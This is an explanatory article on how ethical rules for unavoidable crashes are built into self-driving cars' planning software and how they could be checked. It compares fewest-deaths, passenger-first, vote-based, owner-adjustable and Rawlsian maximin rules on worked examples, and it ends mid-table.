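# How ethical rules are built into self-driving cars and how they are checked

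## How a self-driving car comes to choose between harms

A self-driving car does all of the driving without a human. The hardware and software that do this make up its driving system, which regulators call an automated driving system (ADS). Most of what this system does, such as holding a lane or stopping at a red light, seems to involve no moral choice, but it also controls how much room a cyclist gets and how fast the car passes a row of parked vans. Occasionally it must act when no available path is safe for everyone. The ethical questions are which rule should distribute that danger among the people in and around the car, who should set the rule, and how an outsider could find out which rule a given car follows. Engineers cannot leave the choice of rule open, because the software will steer the car somewhere even without a stated rule.

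On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi with nobody on board struck a 9-year-old crossing midblock in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported this in a preliminary notice, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child came out from behind a tall SUV. According to Waymo's *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026), the car detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation and noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It recorded one injury and no deaths. Once the child was in view, hard braking was perhaps the only option left. Choosing a speed at which to pass the parked vehicles may not look like a dilemma to most people,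 but it was also a decision about risk.

### From sensors to steering

Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, divides the work of a conventional driving system into five steps: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

The car's sensors first gather raw data. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings; cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights; and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust, as Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains. Perception software turns this data into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels such as "pedestrian" or "truck". Prediction software estimates where each object may be over the next few seconds. The planner then generates candidate trajectories, each consisting of a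 path and the speeds along it, and chooses the one with the lowest score under a formula called the cost function. The control system converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking, and the cycle starts again with fresh data a fraction of a second later.

Errors in one step of this chain carry into the next. Kapse notes that if perception misreads a traffic light, the planner may plot a path into a collision while working exactly as designed. Later steps also have less information about the scene, because a detector typically passes on only a box around the object and a label.

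Some systems replace the chain with a single neural network that maps sensor data straight to the controls. ALVINN, a 1989 research vehicle, steered this way. Such end-to-end designs are simpler, but engineers find it hard to trace a bad decision to its cause. Waymo's current design, described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), falls between these two approaches. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road. Both feed another component that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. A separate layer then checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that Tesla and the British company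 Wayve describe their systems in much the same way.

Waymo says the vision-language model is too slow for real-time control. The component best able to interpret a strange scene can therefore do little in the last second before a crash, so any moral rule that applies then has to be built into the fast part of the system.

### Harm, risk and the cost function

Harm is the damage a collision would do to a person, on a scale that here runs from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (dead). Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, define risk as the product of two quantities that both depend on the trajectory:

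risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

The formula multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity, with death rated 1. A 10 per cent chance of an injury rated 0.5 and a 5 per cent chance of death therefore both score 0.05. The formula treats these two risks as equal, though not everyone would agree that they are.

A collision is unavoidable when every trajectory the car can still follow may hurt someone. In *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021) describe a human driver who swerves into the lane of an oncoming self-driving car, which brakes but cannot stop in time. The self-driving car can stay in its lane and hit the other vehicle head-on, move into the opposite lane and risk hitting an uninvolved driver, or steer towards the pavement, where there is a pedestrian.

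Risk enters the car's behaviour through the cost function. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) shows how small the step from ethics to code can be. Its planner seeks to keep down two costs, which in simplified form add up to:

cost = departure from the intended route and speed + *w* × average risk

The weight *w* sets how much risk counts against progress, and a discount makes distant risk count less than imminent risk. Planners differ in whose risk they average. An egoistic planner uses the risk that others pose to the car, an altruistic planner uses the risk that the car poses to others, and a collective planner uses the mean of the two.

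Geisslinger and colleagues use the scene of a car that must pass between a cyclist and a truck. In this version, the numbers are invented, both paths suit the route equally well, and the truck driver is safe either way. Passing near the cyclist gives the passenger a risk of 1 unit and the cyclist 6, while passing near the truck gives the passenger 4 and the cyclist 2. The choice therefore affects the cyclist's risk even if no one crashes. The egoistic planner counts only the passenger's risk and drives near the cyclist. The altruistic planner counts only the cyclist's risk and drives near the truck. The collective planner averages the two risks, which gives 3.5 near the cyclist and 3 near the truck, so it narrowly chooses the truck. If the passenger's risk near the truck rose from 4 to 6, it would choose the path near the cyclist instead.

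### Where a moral choice can sit

How a self-driving car chooses between harms depends partly on the weights in its cost function. These are the easiest part to examine, because each weight is a number that someone can print out and defend.

A hard constraint is a limit that a trajectory must not break, however well it scores on other measures. Waymo's checking layer, for example, tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. A rule never to mount the pavement would also be a hard constraint. It would protect people on the pavement, but it would also prevent the car from swerving onto an empty pavement to avoid a child in the road. Waymo's description gives no numerical values for its limits, so a reader cannot tell where trade-offs end and prohibitions begin.

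Perception software attaches a confidence to each label, and engineers set the detection threshold, which is the confidence needed for the car to brake. If the threshold is low, the car brakes for plastic bags and may get hit from behind, but if it is high, the car misses people. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that smaller objects are harder for sensors to detect, which puts children at a disadvantage before any cost function has run. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral candidate.

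Training also affects how a car chooses between harms. If a dataset contains few people from some group, a detector trained on it may detect them less reliably, and testers may miss the gap unless they measure each group separately. Waymo trains its driving software in simulation with rewards and penalties. An automated evaluator, the Critic, grades the driving for safety, obedience to traffic law and how comfortable the braking feels. This grading weighs comfort against safety, even if no one has written down how much each counts. Cars can also learn from human drivers, but Geisslinger and colleagues cite the objection that observing people teaches a car what is common, which may not be what is ethical.

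The simplest option is to brake in lane and never swerve. Hölzer argues for this as the default because a swerve adds dangers that the system can barely estimate, such as undetected road users and loss of control on a verge. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, permits a swerve only if it is at least as safe for everyone as braking, causes no collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. Another argument for braking in lane is that grip a tyre uses for steering is not available for braking. Geisslinger and colleagues object that this argument is weaker when the obstacles are at different distances, because the path with the shortest stopping distance need not be the best one.

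Robinson and colleagues argue that braking alone is itself a policy and needs a defence like any other. They ask whether it would be right to hit a child in the road when the car could have swerved into a wall. Hölzer does not really answer that question. He recommends braking because present systems predict the result of a swerve poorly, and only until they can manage the uncertainty. If prediction improved, the case for only braking would have to be reconsidered.

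### What the car can measure in the last second

The system knows the position and speed of other road users best. It also classifies each one roughly by type, which lets it guess their mass and vulnerability, and it can compute the closing speed and angle of a possible impact. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate harm from these few quantities. They use kinetic energy as a stand-in for severity, and since this grows with the square of speed, a small drop in speed reduces it by a larger proportion. In Santa Monica, the drop from 17 to 6 mph removed roughly seven eighths of the car's kinetic energy.

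A planner has no data on how many people are inside another vehicle, where they sit or whether they wear seat belts. Geisslinger and colleagues write that it also cannot predict whether a victim will die or survive with serious injuries. Hölzer adds that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and sometimes miscount pedestrians in a group. A real car therefore cannot resolve many popular dilemmas, such as choosing between a doctor and a burglar. Even a simple rule like "save the larger number" depends on a count that may be wrong.

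The collision probabilities are also estimates, because sensors have noise and limited range, perception software may misplace or mislabel an object, and people change their minds about where they are going. For areas the sensors can't see, a planner can assign a higher collision probability to trajectories that pass close by, in case someone steps out, and slow the car accordingly. If a child is hidden behind an SUV, slowing down early may matter more than any rule about what to do in the final moment.

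### From the trolley problem to rules for a fleet

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway trolley who can steer away from five people onto a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander at a switch, and added a case in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. A 2007 study by Hauser and colleagues, as reported by Hölzer, found that about 90 per cent of people accept the switch and about 10 per cent accept the push. Thomson used the name "trolley problem" for the question of why the two cases differ when both trade one life for five. By contrast, a self-driving car's planner works with probabilities instead of certain deaths, and chooses from a continuous range of trajectories instead of two. The bystander also decides once, on the spot, whereas a manufacturer sets the rule long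 beforehand and installs it in a whole fleet. If the fleet meets a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing someone a thousand times, the expected toll is about ten deaths. People disagree about whether engineers should give such dilemmas much attention, but a rule for ordinary risk also has to cover extreme cases.

Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers have put forward several kinds of rule.

| Framework | The rule in one line |
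|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | Take the trajectory with the lowest expected number of deaths. |
| Passenger first | Protect the people inside the car before anyone outside it. |
| Worst-off first (maximin) | Take the option whose worst-off person fares best. |
| Equal or weighted chances | Draw lots, with equal odds or with odds that grow with the number of people an option would save. |
| Fair sharing of risk | Keep the total risk low and also limit how unevenly it falls. |
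| Legal duties | Meet the duties that traffic law sets between road users, and choose only among the options they allow. |

### One scenario for comparing the rules

*Recognize Everyone's Interests* (Scharding, 2020) examines crashes in which someone will die whatever the car does, and defends a rule that leaves part of the decision to chance. The scenario below adapts that kind of case, since the rules are easier to compare on a single example.

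A self-driving car with one passenger cannot stop in time to avoid four pedestrians in the road ahead. It can continue straight, steer left toward one pedestrian, or steer right into a stalled truck.

| Trajectory | Who is in danger | CERTAIN version | RISK version (invented numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, braking | The four pedestrians | All four die | Each dies with probability 0.25 |
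| Left | The single pedestrian | The pedestrian dies | The pedestrian dies with probability 0.8 |
| Right, into the truck | The passenger | The passenger dies | The passenger dies with probability 0.3 |

The CERTAIN version is structured like a trolley problem, while the RISK version is closer to what a car's planning software computes. The probabilities in the RISK version aren't based on crash data, but their order is plausible: a car that brakes in a straight line slows down the most, one that steers left hits an unprotected person at a higher speed, and the passenger is protected by a seat belt and a crumple zone.

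In both versions, everyone outside the chosen path escapes unhurt, and only death counts as harm. The car has no information about anyone's age, sex or health. The RISK numbers give each pedestrian's individual chance of dying, but not whether the four would tend to die or survive together. The scenario also does not specify who, if anyone, broke a traffic rule, although some of the frameworks depend on this.

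## Fewest deaths, by public vote or owner's choice: the Moral Machine and adjustable settings

To apply the fewest-deaths rule, the planner adds up the individual probabilities of death for each trajectory and takes the one with the lowest total:

expected deaths = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here p₁ is the first person's probability of dying if the car follows that trajectory, p₂ is the second person's, and so on for everyone in danger inside or outside the car.

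In the RISK version of the scenario with the four pedestrians, driving straight on gives 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 expected deaths. Steering left gives 0.8 and steering right gives 0.3, so the car steers right and hits the truck. Whether the four pedestrians would tend to die together or separately doesn't change the sum. In the CERTAIN version, left and right tie at one death each, so the rule excludes only the straight path. A designer needs a second rule to decide between the single pedestrian and the passenger.

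### The argument for counting deaths

The argument assumes that every life counts the same, whoever and wherever the person is, and that deaths are bad in proportion to their number, so four are four times as bad as one. It also assumes that only the outcome matters, not whether the car swerved or stayed in its lane, or who broke a traffic rule. Finally, it assumes that a chance of death counts in proportion to its size. Anyone who accepts all four assumptions has accepted the formula.

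The premises are more attractive for a car than for a bystander at a switch, for two reasons. Over a fleet's many emergencies, the rule that minimises expected deaths will very probably also lead to the fewest actual deaths. The rule also suits people who do not know which role they will have in an emergency. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people in the RISK version would have a chance of dying of about 17 per cent if the car drove straight on, 13 per cent if it went left and 5 per cent if it went right.

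The premise that only outcomes matter is probably the most disputed, since the law often treats killing as worse than letting people die. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, consider a human driver who did not create the danger and who stays on course, killing several pedestrians, when swerving would have killed one passer-by. They think the law could excuse this driver but doubt that it would excuse a programmer who wrote the same behaviour into a car, because the programmer decides in advance and deliberately chooses more deaths. If they are right, the distinction between acting and omitting matters much less when software does the driving.

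### The rider with the helmet

Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists. The one wearing a helmet would have a 0.3 probability of dying, and the one without a helmet would have a 0.6 probability. The fewest-deaths rule would steer the car towards the rider with the helmet, as would a rule that minimised injury. The objection is that this makes someone a target for taking a sensible precaution and benefits the rider who didn't take it. Riders who knew of the rule would also have slightly less reason to wear a helmet.

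The incentive to ride without a helmet is probably weak, because helmets still protect their wearers in ordinary crashes and these emergencies are rare. The unfairness is a stronger objection. A designer could remove it by making the car ignore helmets and choose between the riders at random, but expected deaths in a thousand such emergencies would rise from 300 to 450.

In *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rafiee put a similar case to Australians in a survey published in 2025. A pallet falls from a truck, and the car can hit the pallet and kill the car's passenger, swerve into a motorcyclist without a helmet, who would die, or swerve into a fully equipped motorcyclist, who would survive with severe injuries. Most respondents chose to hit the equipped rider. Rafiee takes this as support for the general principle that injury is better than death. This case is easier than the one above, though,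 because nobody has to die.

In the RISK version, the car turns into the truck, so the best-protected person bears the danger, as in the helmet case. Many people who find the helmet case unfair may accept this one, perhaps because the passenger also benefits from the trip.

### What the Moral Machine asked

Some researchers have studied whether the public accepts the rule. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) describes a virtual driving experiment in which people generally spared as many avatars as possible. Other features of the scene, such as a pavement that offered a possible refuge, had limited influence.

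The largest study by far is the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw pictures of a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups of one to five characters would die. Each session had 13 of these dilemmas, drawn from about 26 million possible ones.

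The dilemmas varied nine things at once:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer characters
- young or old
- female or male
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- crossing legally or illegally
- passengers or pedestrians
- staying on course or swerving

For each of the nine, the researchers calculated how much more often visitors spared characters with a feature than characters with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the pictures. The gap between young and old was 0.49, which means that when visitors had to choose between the two, they spared the young about three times out of four.

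The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured women, fit characters and characters of high status. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. These results strongly support the fewest-deaths rule's preference for saving more lives, but not the premise that every life counts the same.

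About 490,000 visitors filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Their sex, age, education, income, politics and religion shifted the strength of the preferences a little, and no group reversed any of them. Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters:

| Cluster | Countries in it | Notable differences |
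|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Used here as the point of comparison |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others | Much weaker preference for the young and for high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, for women and for fit characters; weaker preference for humans over pets |

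Respondents in individualistic cultures cared more about the number of lives saved. Those in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harsher towards people who crossed illegally, and those in countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters over low-status ones. A manufacturer that wanted to follow public opinion would therefore have to decide whose opinion to follow, and perhaps change the car's settings when it crossed a border.

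### How votes became an algorithm

The Moral Machine measured opinions, which have to be turned into a formula before a planner can use them. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, including several of the Moral Machine's researchers, built such a formula from the website's data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They intended it only for dilemmas that cannot be avoided by technical means and that the law does not settle.

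The team used 18,254,285 votes from 1,303,778 visitors. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, called features. Twenty count the characters of each type in the group, such as "male athlete" or "female doctor". The other three give the size of the group, whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

**Learning each voter's weights.** For every voter, the algorithm estimates one weight per feature and scores an outcome by a weighted sum:

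score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + w₂₃ × feature₂₃

People do not answer with perfect consistency, so the model treats each choice as partly random:

probability of preferring outcome X to outcome Z = Φ(score of X − score of Z)

The function Φ, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50 per cent and a difference of 1 into about 84 per cent. The algorithm then searches for the weights that make the voter's choices most probable.

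In the summarising step, the team averaged all the voters' weights in advance into a single list of 23 numbers, because a car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models.

When a dilemma arises, the car uses the averaged weights to score each available outcome and chooses the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting system hardly matters in their model, because the highest-scoring outcome wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option lose because it gained support.

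In an invented example with two features, three voters all give each death a weight of −1 but disagree about how much weight to give the passenger.

| Voter | Weight per death | Extra weight if the dead person is the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | +1.6 |
| Average | −1 | +0.2 |

In the CERTAIN version, the averaged weights give −4 for straight ahead, −1 for left and −0.8 for right. The car hits the truck, so the vote has broken the tie left by the fewest-deaths rule. Voter B wanted the opposite but lost to voter C, whose weight is larger. In this model, a large weight means that a voter's choices follow a feature consistently, so consistent voters affect the average more than those who waver.

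Every outcome on the website was certain, so nobody voted on probabilities. A designer could extend the formula by multiplying each feature by its probability, which in the RISK version gives −1.0 for straight, −0.8 for left and −0.24 for right. That would add an assumption about risk that the voters were never asked about.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step on 3,000 sets of outcomes. They compared the car's choice with the result of a Borda count, in which each option earns points for its place in every voter's ranking. The rankings were sampled from the individual models. The two methods agreed in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure how well averaging reproduces the full vote, not whether the winning outcome is morally right.

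The individual models are also unreliable, because the algorithm has to estimate 23 weights from only about 14 choices per voter. In a test with artificial voters and 10 features, it picked the correct winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4 per cent with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging over so many people to cancel out much of the noise. That is plausible for random mistakes, but averaging cannot remove a bias that most voters share or one that comes from how the website posed the question.

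### What the forced choice left out

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore people's sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this omission produced much of the apparent wish for unequal treatment.

They tested the idea on samples of about 1,170 people each from the United States and Britain, chosen to resemble each country's population. One group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that does the reverse. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results, and 87.7 per cent saved the women. A second group could also choose to have the car treat both equally, and 97.9 per cent did. This group chose equal treatment most often on every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

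Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had contributed to this result, because the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had already tested a more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the given feature. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). But support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, and 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

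The reply also included new data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had set a slider for each of the nine features after their 13 dilemmas. The midpoint of a slider meant equal treatment. Most users still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For sex, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving, the most common position was the midpoint. The sliders clearly conflicted with the dilemmas only on social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider. However, each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference from the dilemmas, which may have kept some answers close to that estimate.

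The two sides agree about numbers and status, and disagree mainly about age. The evidence for an age preference depends on how researchers ask the question, so it is a poor basis for a rule that would lead to older people's deaths. Bigman and Gray add that a survey that forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians might well reveal a racial bias, and that nobody would take the result as a reason to build racist cars.

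Another criticism is that visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues concede that the sample may not match any country's population. They point out that the clusters fit known cultural groupings and that the findings held after they corrected for the sample's make-up. Still, they advise policymakers not to take the data as the final word. They also acknowledge that a real car could never determine with certainty who is in front of it or who would die.

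Rafiee found less support for the fewest-deaths rule. The survey explained the legal position in each of six dilemmas and left out choices based on age or sex. It also offered a random choice, which was the most popular answer in every case except the one with the helmet. Respondents who chose a specific outcome tended to protect whoever had obeyed the law. For example, when the car could avoid five pedestrians crossing illegally only by killing a cyclist, they preferred it to drive on towards the pedestrians. The paper omits the detailed statistics for lack of space, so the size of this majority is unclear, and telling people who is legally at fault may have encouraged them to decide on that basis. Even so, the result suggests that public support for the fewest-deaths rule weakens once people know who caused the danger.

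### Approving of one car and buying another

The surveys described so far asked what cars in general should do. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, also asked people what they would buy. They ran six online surveys of US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Support depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save one. In the third, participants imagined riding with a family member. On average they still rated the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would make it was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers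 at all costs.

Participants did not want the government to impose a rule either. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 21 under a law requiring cars to minimise casualties, compared with 59 without the law. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the arrival of cars that crash less often. They also warn that these early opinions might change. The surveys asked about buying a car, whereas a robotaxi passenger buys only a ride, and the company that runs the fleet sets the rule.

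The car that participants preferred for themselves follows the passenger-first rule, taking the trajectory with the lowest risk to the people inside. It needs another rule for ties. In the RISK version, the passenger is safe if the car goes straight or left. If expected deaths break the tie, the car steers left, where the expected number is 0.8 rather than 1.0. It also steers left in the CERTAIN version. Compared with hitting the truck, steering left spares the passenger a 0.3 chance of death but exposes the single pedestrian to a 0.8 chance. The passenger's priority is absolute, so the car would still steer left if the truck posed only a one-in-a-thousand risk to the passenger. European rules contain a clause against putting passengers first.

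### The ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues propose letting the passenger choose the car's priorities with a three-position knob. In the altruistic position the car sacrifices its passengers to save others, in the egoistic position it sacrifices others to save its passengers, and in the impartial position it minimises deaths. If the passenger is in no danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths among the people outside.

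Their reason is partly legal. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity, which can excuse a person who harms someone else to escape a serious danger. A passenger who sets the knob to egoistic may be able to use this defence because they are protecting their own life. A programmer who makes the same choice for strangers is in no danger, so it is doubtful that the defence applies. The passenger might still have to pay compensation, and Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for the egoistic setting.

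For uncertain outcomes, they replace the three positions with a continuous scale. The passenger's life gets a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and the life of each person outside gets 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each person's weight by that person's probability of death, adds up the results for each path and takes the path with the lowest total. In their example, *x* is 0.6, swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and driving on would kill one person outside with probability 0.9. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the other person's risk were 0.7, driving on would score 0.28 and the car would not swerve, although a car that weighted both lives equally still would.

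Applied to the RISK version, the formula gives these scores:

- straight: 1.0 × (1 − *x*)
- left: 0.8 × (1 − *x*)
- right: 0.3 × *x*

The car hits the truck as long as *x* is below about 0.73, so it turns towards the pedestrian only if the passenger values their own life at more than 2.7 times a stranger's. A mildly selfish setting therefore doesn't change what the car does here, but it does in the CERTAIN version, where any *x* above 0.5 sends the car left.

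### Why free choice could leave owners worse off

Gogoll and Müller argued in 2016 that a mandatory setting is better for everyone than a personal one. In Contissa and colleagues' summary, personal settings lead to results nobody wants, and a mandatory setting that minimises the risk of harm in traffic is in society's considered interest. It follows that cars should sometimes sacrifice their passengers.

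The reasoning has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if none do. In an invented example, two people, A and B, each own a self-driving car and sometimes walk. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in their own car when the other is in its way, and the same chance of being on foot in front of the other's car. As in the RISK version, the car can either hit a truck, which kills the passenger with probability 0.3, or hit the pedestrian, who dies with probability 0.8. The table gives each person's total risk of death, in chances per 10,000.

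| | B chooses fewest deaths | B chooses passenger first |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses fewest deaths** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 11, B: 0 |
| **A chooses passenger first** | A: 0, B: 11 | A: 8, B: 8 |

If B chooses fewest deaths, A can cut their own risk from 3 to 0 by choosing passenger first. If B chooses passenger first, A can cut it from 11 to 8 by doing the same. Passenger first is therefore better for A whatever B chooses, and the same is true for B. If both choose it, each has a risk of 8, compared with 3 if both had chosen fewest deaths. Neither can bring both risks down to 3 alone, but a law requiring both to use the fewest-deaths setting could.

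This argument depends on A and B swapping roles. Someone who never walks would be worse off under the mandatory setting, with a risk of 3 instead of 0 if every car put its passengers first. Someone who only walks would benefit even more than A and B. The argument also depends on passengers being better protected than pedestrians, or fewer in number. If one passenger and one pedestrian faced the same chance of death, the mandatory setting would save nobody.

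Participants in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues wanted other people to have the self-sacrificing car, which fits the table well. The results also point to an option the table leaves out, which is not buying a self-driving car at all. If a mandatory setting kept enough people in more dangerous, human-driven cars, the added risk could outweigh the drop from 8 to 3.

### Five settings in one software agent

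An adjustable car needs software that can follow several moral theories. Millan Blanquel (2021) built such a program and tested it in simulation for a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*. The user picks one of five settings on the car's screen. Each setting ranks the same eight concerns, and the rankings differ only in the first four places.

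| Setting | Highest concern | Second concern |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Harm as few people as possible | Do the least damage to people |
| Distributive justice | Do the least damage to people | Harm as few people as possible |
| Kantian | Do not harm people outside the car | Harm as few people as possible |
| Altruist | Do not harm people outside the car | Do not harm passengers |
| Egoist | Do not harm passengers | Do not harm people outside the car |

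The program first tries to brake. If there is too little time, it checks whether either side is free. If neither is, it compares steering left, steering right and keeping its direction by adding two numbers for each side. One reflects the type of crash and comes from US statistics on fatal accidents. The other reflects what the car would hit, from 0.4 for pedestrians down to 0.1 for objects. Millan Blanquel acknowledges that such numbers may not be enough to justify a decision in a real dilemma. The crash statistics are also a problem because a type of crash can account for many deaths simply by being common.

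In one simulated scene, a car with one passenger meets two pedestrians, with another car to its right and a lorry coming towards it on the left. The car steered right under all five settings. This included the egoist setting, because a legal limit in the program switches that setting off when the people outside outnumber the passengers. With two passengers and one pedestrian, the car kept going and hit the pedestrian under the utilitarian and egoist settings, but swerved under the other three.

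The legal limit makes the egoist setting much milder than the passenger-first rule. In the RISK version, five people are outside the car and one is inside, so the program would switch the setting off and steer into the truck.

### Checking a vote or a setting

These simulations also show that a single crash reveals little about a car's ethical settings. An investigator who saw the car steer right in the first scene could not tell which of the five settings was active. In the RISK version, a car that hits the truck could have any *x* below 0.73.

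An outsider could check much of a vote-based rule on paper. The calculation is short, so anyone with the 23 averaged weights and the car's description of a scene could work out what the car should have done under the rule. Checking the weights themselves would require the original votes, the exact questions and some information about who answered. An inspector would also need proof that the car uses the published weights and that no later update has changed them.

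If the owner chooses the rule, the car needs to record the setting at the time of a crash and the probabilities it calculated for each path, and store them where the owner cannot alter them. A court would need this record to decide whether the passenger can plead necessity, and an insurer would need it to set the premium.

A tester with access to the software could also find the weight by simulating the RISK version and raising the passenger's risk from the truck in small steps until the car turned left instead of right. An impartial car would switch when that risk passed 0.8, and a car with *x* set to 0.6 would switch at about 0.53. If the car switched at a lower risk than its recorded setting implies, it would be giving its passenger more weight than its owner chose.

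## Protecting the worst-off person first: Leben's collision algorithm

The fewest-deaths rule adds up everyone's risk, so a large risk to one person can count for less than smaller risks to several others. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben proposed judging each trajectory only by the risk to the person worst off. For each trajectory, the car finds the person with the lowest chance of survival, then takes the trajectory on which that lowest chance is highest.

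### The original position

The idea comes from John Rawls, the American political philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would agree on for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He called this imagined negotiation the original position and their lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. Someone who may turn out to be rich or poor has no reason to push for rules that suit only the rich. Rawls argued that people in this position would follow the maximin rule, choosing principles that make the worst-off members of society as well off as possible.

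Leben applies the same negotiation to a crash. The people in danger bargain over their chances of survival without knowing who will be the passenger and who will be a pedestrian. Following Rawls, Leben assumes that self-interested people would then choose by maximin. In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), Leben adds that morality exists to make self-interested beings cooperate, and that maximin does this best. Rawls was writing about the institutions of a whole society, and Leben extended the reasoning to a single crash.

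### The algorithm step by step

1. Estimate each person's chance of survival on each trajectory.
2. Find the lowest of these chances for each trajectory.
3. Take the trajectory whose lowest chance is highest.
4. If trajectories tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next lowest. If no values are left, choose at random.

Leben would estimate each person's chance of survival from databases of past crashes, using the relative speed, the angle of impact and how well protected the person is. The estimate also uses age and size if the car can detect them, and average values if it can't. Leben excludes social facts such as religion or occupation. An older pedestrian is less likely to survive a given impact, so the car is more likely to avoid that person, contrary to the preference for sparing younger people that the Moral Machine found.

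In the RISK version, the comparison comes out as follows.

| Trajectory | Lowest chance of survival | Who has it | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, braking | 0.75 | Each of the four pedestrians | 1.0 |
| Left | 0.2 | The single pedestrian | 0.8 |
| Right, into the truck | 0.7 | The passenger | 0.3 |

The car brakes straight ahead, although that trajectory has the highest expected number of deaths. In a thousand such emergencies, about 1,000 people would die, compared with 300 if the car hit the truck each time. The number of pedestrians doesn't change the result. If a hundred were in the road, each with a 0.25 chance of dying, the car would still go straight, with 25 expected deaths.

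Leben predicts that maximin might lead to fewer fatal collisions than the fewest-deaths rule, though to more collisions overall, and suggests simulating millions of interactions to test this. In the RISK version, if the four pedestrians would all live or all die together, the chance of a fatal collision is 25 per cent straight ahead and 30 per cent into the truck, so maximin does better on that measure. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one of them dies rises to 68 per cent, and maximin does worse.

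### Two ways to break a tie

In the CERTAIN version, someone dies on every trajectory, so the lowest chance of survival is 0 on all three. Without a tie-break, a trajectory that kills four people therefore ranks the same under the rule as one that kills one person.

Leben has defended two tie-breaks. The 2017 version, which Leben later named Maximin+, sets aside every value equal to the tied minimum. The book replaces it with leximin, which sets aside only one such value at a time.

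| Trajectory | Survival chances | Left over under Maximin+ | Left over under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
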